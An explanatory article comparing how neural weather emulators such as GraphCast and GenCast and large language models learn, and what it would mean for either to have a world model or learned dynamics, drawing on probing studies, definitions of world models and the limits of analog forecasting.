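# Weather emulators and the debate over world models in large language models

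## What do weather emulators and language models do, and what is disputed about each?

A weather emulator is a neural network trained on past weather to compute the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. Around 2022, emulators began to rival the best forecasts from physics-based models, at first for about a week ahead. By October 2026, they had started to do so about a month ahead, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), a review of the field. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on text to predict how the text continues. Both learn from examples, without anyone programming the laws of motion into a typical emulator or grammar and geography into a language model.

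Meteorologists disagree about whether emulators have learned the dynamics of the atmosphere, meaning the rules by which one state leads to the next, or only patterns that happen to give small errors. Computer scientists, linguists and philosophers disagree about whether language models contain some model of the world that texts describe, or only the statistics of the texts. Such questions are easier to study in weather because physicists have equations for much of what governs the atmosphere, whereas most of what people write about has no such equations. Physicists worked these equations out long before anyone trained a network on the atmosphere, so they can use them as an independent check on an emulator's behaviour.

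### Forecasts from equations, forecasts from data

The older method, numerical weather prediction, uses a computer to solve approximations to the equations of atmospheric physics. A weather centre first estimates the present state of the atmosphere by combining new observations with its previous short forecast, a step called data assimilation. The computer then steps the equations for wind, pressure, temperature and moisture forward in time on a grid that covers the globe. Individual clouds and gusts are too small for the grid, so modellers add approximate formulas for their average effect. At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), a supercomputer took about an hour to produce HRES, a single detailed ten-day forecast. Since small errors in the starting state grow, ECMWF also runs an ensemble, ENS, whose 50 members start from slightly different states. Forecasters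 use the spread among the members to estimate how likely different outcomes are. More computing power improves these forecasts. But Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) point out in *GraphCast* that the huge archives of past weather do not directly improve them, and that experts have to improve the equations and approximations by hand.

GraphCast, which Lam and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, learns from those archives instead. It represents the weather at one moment as a grid of 721 by 1,440 points, about 28 kilometres apart at the equator. Each point has 227 numbers. Five describe conditions at or near the surface, such as rainfall and the temperature two metres up. The rest give six quantities at each of 37 pressure levels: temperature, humidity, three components of wind, and geopotential, which is roughly the height at which a given pressure occurs. The full grid contains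 235,680,480 numbers.

The network is a function from such states to such states. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write the recipe that nearly all emulators share as

$$x(t + \Delta t) = NN_\theta(x(t))$$

where $x(t)$ is the state at time $t$, $\Delta t$ is the time step, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the network. The step is often between 6 and 24 hours. Pangu-Weather, an emulator from the Chinese company Huawei, consists of four separate networks with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours; for a long forecast the 24-hour network usually takes the big steps and the others fill in the hours between. GraphCast has a step of six hours and takes two states as input, the current one and the one from six hours before. Its 36.7 million parameters first translate the grid into an internal mesh, then pass information between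 neighbouring and distant points of the mesh, and finally translate the result back into a change to add to the current state.

Lam and colleagues needed a long record of complete atmospheric states to set GraphCast's parameters, but no instrument has ever measured the air at a million points and 37 levels. They used a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. GraphCast trained on 39 years of ERA5, from 1979 to 2017. ERA5 is the ECMWF reanalysis on which most emulators train, and it comes from a numerical model that has a grid spacing of about 31 kilometres and is repeatedly corrected with new observations. Some physics therefore reaches the emulator through its training data, even if its designers don't build any in.

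During training, the network predicts the next state from a pair of past states, and the training program calculates the loss, which measures how far the prediction is from the ERA5 data for that moment. GraphCast's loss is the average squared difference, with different weights for different heights; other emulators use the average absolute difference. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with another date. The loss has no terms for Newton's laws or the conservation of mass.

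GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead in a single step. Longer forecasts require a rollout, in which the model's output is fed back in as its next input. The second step uses one real state and one predicted state, and every later step uses only the model's own predictions. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Lam and colleagues prepared the model for this by lengthening the rollouts on which they computed the loss, from one step early in training to twelve steps, or three days, at the end. Training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's specialised chips, and the trained model can produce a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one of them.

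Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time, using weather from 2018, which the network had not seen. GraphCast had the smaller error on 90 percent of them. Many of the combinations where HRES did better were in the stratosphere, where the training loss gave errors the least weight.

However, training with a squared-error loss favors blurry forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. If a storm ten days from now may pass either north or south of an island, a forecast that picks one track risks a large error. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error shows a weak storm spread over both tracks. GraphCast's forecasts do get blurrier with lead time, while HRES, which uses its equations to compute a single outcome, stays sharp.

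Generative ensemble models avoid the smear by drawing samples. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, also at Google DeepMind, trained a network to represent the probability distribution

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, x_{t-1})$$

that is, how likely each possible next state is, given the last two. GenCast is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. It starts each 12-hour step from pure random noise and refines the noise repeatedly, in light of the two preceding states, until a plausible change in the weather emerges. Different noise gives a different but equally detailed future. Thirty steps make a 15-day forecast, and Price and colleagues ran 50 of them to get an ensemble the size of ENS. Seven days before Typhoon Hagibis reached Japan in October 2019, GenCast's tracks for the storm fanned out widely; closer to landfall they drew together. Over the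 whole of 2019 GenCast scored better than ENS on 97.4 percent of 1,320 targets.

### Next-token prediction

A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its input is the sequence of tokens so far and its output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. During training the right answer is simply the token that comes next in the text, and the loss, cross-entropy, is

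$$-\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

or minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A model that gave it a probability of one half incurs a loss of 0.69; at one in a hundred the loss is 4.6. The rest is as in weather: shift the parameters to lower the loss, and repeat over an enormous amount of text. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, appends it to the input and runs again. This is a rollout too, and it resembles GenCast's more than GraphCast's, because each step samples one possibility and does not average over them.

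The same procedure works on sequences that are not language. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on records of the board game Othello. The model's vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc, and each game counted as a sentence. The model learned to continue games with legal moves, although it never received the rules or a picture of the board.

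| | Weather emulator | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One or two recent states of the atmosphere, on a grid | The tokens so far |
| Output | The next state, or a sample of possible next states | A probability for each possible next token |
| Loss | Usually squared or absolute error against the reanalysis | Cross-entropy on the actual next token |
| Source of data | About 40 years of ERA5 | Text, mostly by people |
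| What researchers can check | The weather that followed, and physical relations known from elsewhere | The actual next token, and answers to questions with known answers; in Othello, also the board behind the moves |

The first row obscures the largest difference, which is in the input. An emulator receives the state of the system it predicts, though at coarse resolution and with some variables missing. A language model receives only what people wrote, not the state of affairs behind the words. Even in Othello, the training data contain moves but not board positions. Chatbots are also trained further after next-token prediction, which considerably changes how they behave. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, remarks that the public ignored GPT-3 and was then amazed by ChatGPT, a fine-tuned version of it.

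### The dispute about weather

Both sides of the weather dispute accept that the forecasts are good. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023), the atmospheric scientist Gregory Hakim and the physicist Sanjit Masanam found it unclear whether emulators "have encoded atmospheric dynamics, or simply pattern matching" that keeps the forecast error small. Later work has mostly kept this framing. They ran Pangu-Weather through four textbook experiments and concluded that its physics was realistic. Others describe emulators as simulators without much argument. Lam, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) introduced GraphCast in *Science* as a "learned weather simulator", and the survey *World Models* (2026) suggests reading emulators as learned world models of the atmosphere whose step from one state to the next implicitly captures the fluid dynamics.

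Popular accounts, by contrast, have tended to describe weather emulators as pattern matchers. Scientific American's *AI Weather Forecasting Can’t Replace Humans—Yet* (2024) describes GraphCast and most of its rivals as statistical models, which may base a forecast on similar days in the past. In a University of California news release, Lerner and Cerf credit only the traditional models with "understanding" physics (the quotation marks are theirs). Some specialists share at least part of this view. Jin-Ho Yoon, the corresponding author of a study of GenCast, says in *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* that the variety within today's AI ensembles is "limited by statistical properties rather than grounded in physical law". His criticism concerns only that variety, so it could be right even if emulators do more than match patterns.

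Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether emulators learn atmospheric dynamics or learn how weather evolves "the way one learns a video". Someone who has watched a clip often enough can predict the next frame without knowing why things in it move. A video also plays backward as easily as forward, and part of the group's evidence comes from networks that it trained to predict yesterday's weather from today's. The group takes a position between the two views, accepting that emulators have learned some aspects of the dynamics. It also finds that more complete training data make a network behave more like the physical system but forecast less accurately.

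### The dispute about language

Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known case against language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks, bytes or movements of the mouth, and meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. To understand an expression is to recover the intent from it. Intents concern things outside language, so a system trained only on form, they argue, never encounters them and cannot learn the relation, however much text it gets.

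They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies very well. One day it cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It handles small talk well. When the remaining speaker describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", since that reply usually followed messages with similar wording. Then a bear attacks, and the speaker asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never connected the words "stick" or "bear" with anything, and Bender and Koller conclude that it would fail. They tried a similar plea on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got a useless answer, though this is little evidence about the far stronger models of 2026. But their argument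 is about what training on form could ever achieve, and they predict that a sufficiently sensitive test will always expose such a system.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced the term "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Much of their paper concerns harms, such as the bias that models absorb from web text. In an often-cited passage, they describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. They also deny that anything a model writes rests on "any model of the world", and argue that its text seems coherent because human readers cannot help looking for an intention behind words. People have since applied the label to systems quite unlike those of 2021, as *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) observes. It argues against a strong version of the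 thesis, which holds that word co-occurrence, surface syntax and similar patterns ultimately explain everything a model does.

On the other side, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network that learns to predict the next word accurately "is learning a world model", because text is a projection of the world. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell contrasts this with the views of Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun, who credit the success of language models largely to approximate retrieval from a vast store of memorised text. She also cites a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether some models trained only on text could, in principle, understand language in a non-trivial sense. Li and colleagues made the question testable by asking whether a network memorises "surface statistics" or relies on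 an internal representation of the process that generates its sequences. Lupyan calls the parrot label an insult to people's intelligence. In April 2026, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* still described the debate as central to the field.

The two sides are partly discussing different things. Bender and Koller are mainly concerned with meaning, which for them requires a link to what speakers intend. Li and colleagues are looking for a representation of a state, such as the positions of the discs on an Othello board. A network could have such a representation without having meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, since a board position inside an Othello model communicates nothing to anyone. The weather dispute parallels only the question about states and how they change, because weather isn't intended to communicate anything.

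## What does it mean to have a world model or to have learned the dynamics?

"World model" has no agreed meaning, and a network can have a world model in one sense but not in another. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) distinguishes researchers who want a representation for understanding the present situation from those who want a generator of possible futures. This distinction is too coarse to specify what someone means by saying that GraphCast or a chatbot has a world model. The term has four narrower senses in use: a learned simulator, a representation of state, recovery of every valid continuation, and a causal model for answering what-if questions.

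### A learned simulator

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber popularised the term in modern deep learning with *World Models* (2018), for which they trained networks on video games. In a car-racing game, one network compressed each image into 32 numbers, $z_t$. Another learned to predict the next set of numbers from the current ones, the player's action $a_t$ and its own memory of earlier frames, $h_t$:

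$$P(z_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$$

These two networks made up the world model, and a separate controller with only 867 parameters steered the car. The car wobbled on corners and averaged 632 points when the controller received only $z_t$, but adding $h_t$ raised the average to 906, enough to count as solving the game. For a second game, in which the player dodges fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside the world model's predicted version of the game and then moved it to the real one.

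GraphCast is a world model in this sense almost by definition. Lam and colleagues call it a "one-step learned simulator", and it lacks only the action, since nobody controls the atmosphere. A language model simulates text in much the same way, but the dispute is about whether it also simulates what the text describes. Calling GraphCast a world model doesn't settle whether it has learned the dynamics either, because a program that found a similar day in the archive and copied what happened next would also turn one state into another.

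*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) divides a conventional simulator into a state, a rule that advances the state, and a renderer that turns the state into observations. In GraphCast the state and the rendering are the same grid of temperatures, winds and so on, so a researcher can read and change the state between any two steps. A language model produces only tokens between steps, and any state it holds is somewhere in its activations, without labels. The paper therefore treats whether anyone can set a generative model's state as a separate question from what the model represents.

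### A representation of state

The most precise definition of a world model as a representation comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. All three also worked on the Othello study. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is the living room, and a camera turns it into data by a process they call $\alpha$. The first part of the robot's network, $f_1$, turns the data into activations, and the rest, $f_2$, turns the activations into commands for the motors. Now take a simple description of the world, $\varphi$, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. The activations contain a world model if some simple function $g$ can read that position from them:

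$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

The small circle means "applied after", so the steps on the right-hand side go from right to left: observing the room, running the first part of the network, and reading the activations. The answer has to match what someone would get by looking at the room and marking the floor plan, though an approximate match is enough in practice. The function $g$ has to be simple, usually linear, because a complicated one could compute the position itself, and a match would then reveal little about the network.

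This isn't yet enough, because the position might already be plain in the camera image. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function of the raw input gives the same answer. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of some facts, such as which capital belongs to which country. A map of the world inside a language model may therefore have been in the data from the start, and so fail this condition. A theorem by Floris Takens raises a similar problem for physical systems. Suppose a system has $n$ variables and an instrument records only one number at each moment. Under mild conditions, a window of $2n+1$ successive readings already contains a smoothly distorted copy of the whole system. A network trained on the readings might therefore seem to have discovered the hidden variables when the readings, placed side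 by side, already contained them in distorted form.

They add two conditions. A world model is "emergent" if no equally simple function can read it from the output, since otherwise the task itself more or less forces the network to have it. It is "causal" if the rest of the network uses it. Their example of a causal world model comes from a network that other researchers trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether the writer liked the product, and fixing it at zero or one made the network write a negative or a positive review.

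Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition is easy to apply to weather forecasting, although they do not do so themselves. The world is the atmosphere, $\alpha$ is the whole process of observation and data assimilation, and the input is a pair of ERA5 states. If a probe can read the temperature over Paris from GraphCast's activations, the result fails the "learned" condition, because that temperature is one of the inputs. The rotation of the air around a storm fails too, because it is a linear function of the input, calculated from differences between neighbouring winds. A better target would be a quantity that is hidden or that takes a complicated calculation to obtain.

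A language model has to infer the state of the world from its input more often than a weather emulator does. For example, a list of Othello moves doesn't show which discs have since changed colour. Working out the current board takes many steps, each depending on earlier ones, so if a linear probe can read the board from the network's activations, that would probably count as a world model.

The definition covers states but not how they change. A system can behave well without having a world model in this sense. For example, a program could predict every tic-tac-toe board from a lookup table of move sequences, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg see no use in saying that such a program has a model of the game. They also note that Ha and Schmidhuber's "world model" need not contain a world model by this definition.

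*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) offers one explanation of why training might produce such a representation. It starts from the known negative result that many different sets of hidden variables can fit the same observations equally well, then considers an idealised learner that prefers simple functions. It proves that this learner gains nothing by recovering the hidden variables first when it has a single task, but does gain when it has enough tasks that become easier once those variables are known. Predicting the next token of all kinds of text plausibly resembles the second case, though the theorem concerns simplified learners and does not establish what any particular language model contains.

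### Every valid continuation

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, judge a model purely by what it can produce. They assume that the world is a deterministic finite automaton, which is a finite list of states with a rule for which tokens each state allows and where each token leads. In a city the states could be intersections and the tokens turns. A model $m$ recovers the world $W$ if

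$$L^W(q) = L^m(s)$$

for every valid state $q$ and every sequence $s$ that leads there. The left side is the set of all valid continuations from $q$. The right side is the set of all continuations that the model would produce after $s$ with more than negligible probability. The model must never send a taxi down a street that does not exist, and must never rule out one that does. It must also treat two routes to the same corner alike.

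A complete lookup table for tic-tac-toe would pass this test and fail the previous one. Conversely, a network may contain a readable representation of the board and still produce illegal moves because a later part of the network misuses it.

The definition applies only loosely to English prose and the atmosphere, because neither has a finite list of states. GenCast fits it better than GraphCast, which produces only one continuation. GenCast produces samples, which can be checked for whether they cover everything the atmosphere might do and nothing it could not. A meteorologist can often spot an invalid continuation in a single forecast, because physical relations exclude many impossible states. Detecting that a valid continuation is missing is harder and requires comparing many forecasts with their outcomes. Ordinary text has no comparable way to rule out continuations, except in passages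 about games, arithmetic and other subjects with explicit rules.

### A causal model

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes a scale of models proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. The simplest is a lookup table of fixed answers. A map of the solar system does more. It shows, for example, which planet is nearest the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show their future positions, but not how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. That requires a simulator that includes gravity. Mitchell compared some of what language models seem to contain with maps, and their tracking of who does what in a story with an orrery. She knew of little evidence at the time for detailed causal simulation in language models.

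The scale fits emulators well, although neither Mitchell nor Andreas applies it to emulators there. An emulator could be an excellent orrery that accurately predicts the weather the atmosphere normally produces, but still give nonsensical results if someone added a heat source that has never existed. Much of the weather dispute is about whether emulators are orreries or simulators.

A model that takes actions as inputs is not necessarily causal. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) give the condition under which its predictions describe the effect of an action: the actions in the data were random, or at least the recorded state includes everything that influenced both action and outcome. Suppose pilots seed clouds only when rain already looks likely to them, for reasons not recorded in the data. A model trained on their flights would predict more rain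 after seeding even if seeding did nothing.

GraphCast has no input for actions. In *Earth System World Model for What-If Simulations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call such emulators passive forecasters and build an alternative for forests. They trained a network on a simulator's output, treating each year's ordinary change in canopy height as an action. A user can then specify a cut in height and see the predicted effect on biomass. With no action, the network's average relative error over a long rollout was 16.2 percent for young forests, against 18.0 percent for a plain emulator. For mature forests it was slightly worse, at 22.1 percent against 21.6. The predicted heights responded to the user's edits in the right order, but Wang and colleagues did not compare them with a simulator run in which trees were felled. Kori and Russo's condition gives a reason to make that comparison,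 because a dry year can change both height and biomass without either causing the other.

People can ask a language model what-if questions in plain words. A correct answer may come from a causal model, or from a text in which someone had already worked it out.

### The emulator's state is mostly given

The phrase "learned the dynamics" needs a meaning of its own. Lam and colleagues assume that the atmosphere has a true state $s_t$ at each moment and a rule $F$ that carries it to the next:

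$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t)$$

An emulator has learned the dynamics to the extent that it has acquired from data a rule that gives the same results as $F$, including for states that the atmosphere could reach but the archive does not contain.

An emulator's input already contains much of $s_t$. GraphCast, for example, is given the pressure over Iceland, so the doubt is about whether it has learned the rule for how the state changes. A language model has to infer the situation from words, so it may lack an accurate state as well as the rule. The 2026 survey *World Models* draws the general distinction that a model's state may coincide with the true one when the model observes everything, and that otherwise the model must infer a state from the history. None of the definitions above compares emulators with language models on this point, so the comparison here is based on what each kind of model gets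 as input.

In a talk, *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas uses an old example in which Janet plans to buy Jack a top. Penny tells her not to, because he already has one, and begins a sentence about what Jack will do. The text doesn't state that a second top would be unwelcome, or which top a later "it" refers to. If a language model continues with Jack delighted by the gift, it may have lost track of what he owns, or it may have kept track and be wrong about how people react to duplicates. We can't tell which from the continuation alone. By contrast, when GraphCast starts from an accurate state and moves a storm in the wrong direction, the most likely cause is the rule it learned for how the weather changes.

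GraphCast's input is incomplete. It includes neither sea ice nor sea temperature, though both affect the air above them. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe the true state, and they also supply the state from six hours earlier because it may contain information about what is missing. In their early experiments, two input states worked better than one, but a third did not help enough to justify the extra memory. Sea ice is therefore partly like an unstated fact in a story. Finding it represented inside the network would be stronger evidence of inference than finding air temperature, which the input includes. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) searches GraphCast's activations for interpretable features in general.

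GraphDOP, an experimental model at ECMWF, is closer to a language model. It learns from raw satellite and station measurements without any reanalysis, so its training data contain no ready-made map of the atmosphere. Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues describe the network in *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025). It combines the measurements into 1,024 numbers at each of 40,320 points, moves these forward in time, and converts the result into predicted measurements. They calculated how much a small change in each satellite reading would alter a forecast. For a twelve-hour temperature forecast for Kerguelen, a remote island in the southern Indian Ocean, the readings that mattered most lay to the west, where the wind usually comes from. For forecasts of the pressure in Ireland during a storm in November 2022, the important readings lay further west as the forecast period grew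 longer.

Laloyaux and colleagues conclude that GraphDOP builds an internal representation of the Earth system. The pattern is what one would expect if it did, but these calculations show only which inputs affect the output. A network could respond to upwind readings without holding anything like a map of pressure. Laloyaux and colleagues call their own comparison with the equations of a physics-based model speculative.

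An inferred state also need not resemble the one a physicist would choose. Brodjian and colleagues point out that, to predict optimally, a network needs to keep only the differences in its history that affect its future observations. If two situations would always lead to the same text, a language model can predict that text optimally without distinguishing them.

### What counts as the truth about the weather

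Claims that an emulator "obeys physics" or "matches reality" can rest on four different references.

| Reference | What it offers | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The equations | Relations that hold for any real flow of air, such as conservation of mass | Nobody can solve them for the whole atmosphere down to the smallest eddy |
| Numerical weather prediction | A complete simulated atmosphere that can start from any state | Its grid is coarse, and it uses simplified formulas for clouds and turbulence |
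| Reanalysis | An estimate of past weather at every grid point | Part of it comes from a numerical model, and it covers only what happened |
| Raw observations | Measurements at a given place and time | They are sparse and uneven, and instruments have errors |

Some familiar physical checks are approximations too. The balance between wind and pressure, for instance, holds well for large weather systems away from the equator but poorly for thunderstorms.

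Reanalysis is the reference that researchers most often treat as the truth. Hoffman, Privé and Bourassa (2017) stress in *Comments on "Reanalyses and Observations"* that its starting guess is always a forecast made from the previous analysis. Corrections from new observations then change the fields in ways that the model's equations did not produce, so a reanalysis need not obey those equations exactly from one time to the next. Some quantities, such as soil moisture, have hardly any direct observations to correct them, according to the glossary of the American Meteorological Society.

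In *Reanalyses and Observations* (2016), the philosopher Wendy Parker nevertheless argues that the gap between reanalyses and ordinary measurements is smaller than people assume, because measurements often involve inference too. She argues that the most important difference is how well scientists understand the errors and uncertainties of each. This difference is practical and varies by quantity. Lam and colleagues left rainfall out of their comparison with HRES because ERA5's rainfall has known biases. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI climate models, uses ERA5 as the truth but acknowledges that observations poorly constrain ERA5's rainfall and some of its climate trends.

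The choice of reference data can change which model appears more accurate. In their main comparison, Lam and colleagues judged GraphCast against ERA5 but HRES against the starting states of later HRES forecasts, because HRES measured against ERA5 would have had an error before its forecast began. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that emulators trained on ECMWF's operational starting states clearly beat its physics-based model in mountains when those same states served as the truth. The emulators lost most of that advantage when measured against ERA5, which smooths out temperature differences between peaks and valleys, so the finer detail they reproduced counted as error.

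Emulators' errors usually look larger when measured against instruments than against ERA5. In *MAUSAM* (2025), a test of emulators during the South Asian monsoon, errors at 458 Indian weather stations exceeded errors against ERA5 by 15 to 45 percent, and at about two weeks ahead the two differed by a factor of about two. Some of this gap is expected, because a thermometer measures one spot and a grid value represents hundreds of square kilometres. But some may come from ERA5 itself. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) warns that emulators may inherit ERA5's biases, which a test against ERA5 would then miss. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reduces this risk by testing its model on weather stations absent from training.

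Weather station records cannot be used to check an emulator's answers to what-if questions, because they only cover weather that happened. Those answers can only be checked against the equations and numerical models. When an emulator and a numerical model disagree about a hypothetical case, the numerical model may be wrong, especially if the answer depends on clouds.

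## Could good predictions come from matching remembered cases?

A forecaster who knew no physics could search old weather maps for a day like today and predict that tomorrow will be like the day that followed. Meteorologists call the matching day an analog and the method analog forecasting. People who call an emulator a pattern matcher, or a language model a parrot, often mean something similar, that the network stores cases from its training data and continues a new case the way a similar one continued. Whether this could explain good predictions depends on how much data it takes to find a close enough match.

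### Why good analogs are rare

In principle, a close match always turns up eventually. *The prediction of future from the past* (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012) connects the method to Poincaré's recurrence theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that a system confined to a limited range of states will return as close as anyone likes to an earlier state, though this may take a long time.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz looked for natural analogs in order to measure how quickly two similar states of the atmosphere drift apart. Platzer, Yiou and colleagues write in *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances* (2021) that he described each state by the heights of three pressure surfaces at about 1,000 points over the Northern Hemisphere. His archive held about 3,650 states, two a day for five years. Lorenz reported "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones".

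Huug van den Dool later estimated that the archive would have to span about $10^{30}$ years for two flows over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere to match to within observational error. The universe is about $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ years old. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case* cites his estimate to explain why past cases are a poor guide to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Six past cases chosen for their similarity to the current one then developed very differently.

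A simplified calculation shows where such huge numbers come from. Suppose 30 features describe the weather, each varies independently of the others, and a past state is close enough on any one of them with probability 0.1. The probability that it matches on all 30 is

$$p = 0.1^{30} = 10^{-30}$$

An archive of $L$ independent states contains at least one match with probability $1-(1-p)^L$, where $p$ is the probability that a single state matches. A 95 percent chance of a match requires $L$ to be about $3/p$, or $3 \times 10^{30}$ states. Platzer and colleagues give Van den Dool's result in the same form. The 30 features and the 0.1 probability of matching each one are round numbers for illustration, but the probabilities multiply in the same way for other values. Here, each additional feature makes the necessary archive ten times longer.

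GraphCast's 39 years of training data, at one state every six hours, come to about 57,000 states. Even if they were all independent, which they aren't, a forecaster could match only about four features, according to the formula. Accepting worse matches would still require far more data. If a past state were close enough on each feature half the time, a match on all 30 would take about three billion states, and a bad match soon gives a bad forecast because small differences grow. Platzer and colleagues also find that the typical distance to the best match shrinks in proportion to $L^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the system effectively varies. Halving the distance therefore takes $2^d$ times as much data, which is four times as much for a system with two dimensions and about a billion times as much for one with 30.

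Analogs still have some use. One operational scheme searched 28 years of data for the 40 best matches to the current weather, discarded those whose previous ten days had gone differently, and averaged the ten best that remained. Beyond two days ahead, its forecasts were better than assuming that the weather would not change, which is a very weak baseline.

### How forty years of data can be enough

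Emulators need so little data mainly because they don't have to find a match. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that analog forecasting is essentially nearest-neighbour regression, which copies the outcome of the closest example, whereas an emulator fits a smooth function to all the examples at once. Suppose the output is always twice the input, and the examples have inputs of 1, 2 and 5. For a new input of 4, the nearest neighbour is 5, so copying its output gives 10. A straight line fitted to the examples gives the right answer, 8.

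The difference becomes enormous with more inputs. A linear rule with 30 inputs has 31 coefficients (one for each input and a constant), so 31 suitable noise-free examples determine it exactly. Covering the same 30 inputs with close matches took $3 \times 10^{30}$ states in the calculation above. The rules of the atmosphere are far from linear and an emulator has millions of parameters, so it needs more data than this comparison suggests. Still, the amount of data needed to fit a function depends on how complicated the rule is, not directly on how many states the atmosphere can be in.

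Matching is also easier because, over six hours, the weather in a place depends mostly on the weather around it. Even a jet stream of 200 kilometres an hour carries air only 1,200 kilometres in that time. An emulator can therefore learn about different parts of the world separately. If ten regions each have three of the 30 features, a match for one region takes only about 3,000 states, and GraphCast's archive would contain about 57 matches for each region. The matches for different regions would come from different dates, perhaps 1987 for Spain and 2003 for Poland, and would have to fit together at the edges, where the wind leaving one region enters the next. Emulators also learn from similar weather in other places, which can add to the examples for a region.

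Hassanzadeh and colleagues add that emulators predict a coarse version of the weather, in which errors grow more slowly than in the real atmosphere, and that the old estimates may have assumed too many dimensions. They think the learning algorithm is perhaps more important. *Machine Learning for Climate Physics and Simulations* (Lai, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2024) cites weather forecasting as a success of networks without built-in physics "when data is abundant and stationary", where stationary means that the statistics of the weather stay the same. Forty years of data are abundant for fitting a function, even though they are far too few to find a past match for the whole globe's weather.

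### Are local patterns an alternative to dynamics?

These calculations rule out the simplest version of pattern matching, in which an emulator looks up a whole day's weather. A defender of the pattern-matching view could reply that an emulator instead matches many small patterns and combines them.

But numerical weather prediction also works on local patterns. Many numerical models calculate the next temperature at a grid point from the current temperatures there and at neighbouring points, and the wind between them. If the air to the west is colder and the wind is from the west, the temperature falls. The program applies the same formula at every point, at each time step. Nobody concludes from this that the program fails to represent the dynamics, because the laws of fluid motion are mostly rules about how neighbouring bits of air affect each other.

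Local rules can also cover far more cases than the archive contains. Suppose each of the ten regions has three features, and each feature can take ten distinguishable values. A region then has 1,000 possible states, and the ten regions together have $1000^{10}$, or $10^{30}$. An emulator that learned what happens in each of the 1,000 local states, and how neighbouring regions affect each other, could forecast all $10^{30}$ combinations, nearly all of which have never occurred.

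Analog forecasting itself comes closer to learned dynamics as its users improve it. They now often take a few dozen analogs and fit a linear function to them, so that the forecast takes account of how today differs from each past case. Platzer and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this captures the local Jacobian of the real system. The Jacobian is a table of how much each variable will change at the next step if another variable changes slightly now. If the state at one time is $s$ and the atmosphere's rule carries it to $F(s)$, then for a small change $\delta$

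$$F(s + \delta) \approx F(s) + J\delta$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian at $s$. Anyone who has $F(s)$ and $J$ knows what the real system does near $s$, including in cases that nobody has recorded. That is part of the dynamics, and the forecaster got it by comparing remembered cases.

So matching local patterns is often how an emulator has learned some dynamics. It remains a rival explanation to learning dynamics if the patterns depend on something that only accompanied the cause in the archive. Suppose storms on a certain track usually weakened near a certain coast because the water there was cold. An emulator without sea temperature among its inputs might learn to weaken every storm at that position. Its average error would be small as long as the water stayed cold, but its forecasts would be badly wrong in a year when the water was warm. Researchers can't use forecast scores for ordinary years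 to distinguish this shortcut from a rule about heat and moisture.

### Approximate retrieval in language

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati makes a similar case about language models in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), where he calls them "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts a word from the $n-1$ words before it by counting what followed those words in the training text. On this view, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, is roughly a 3001-gram model.

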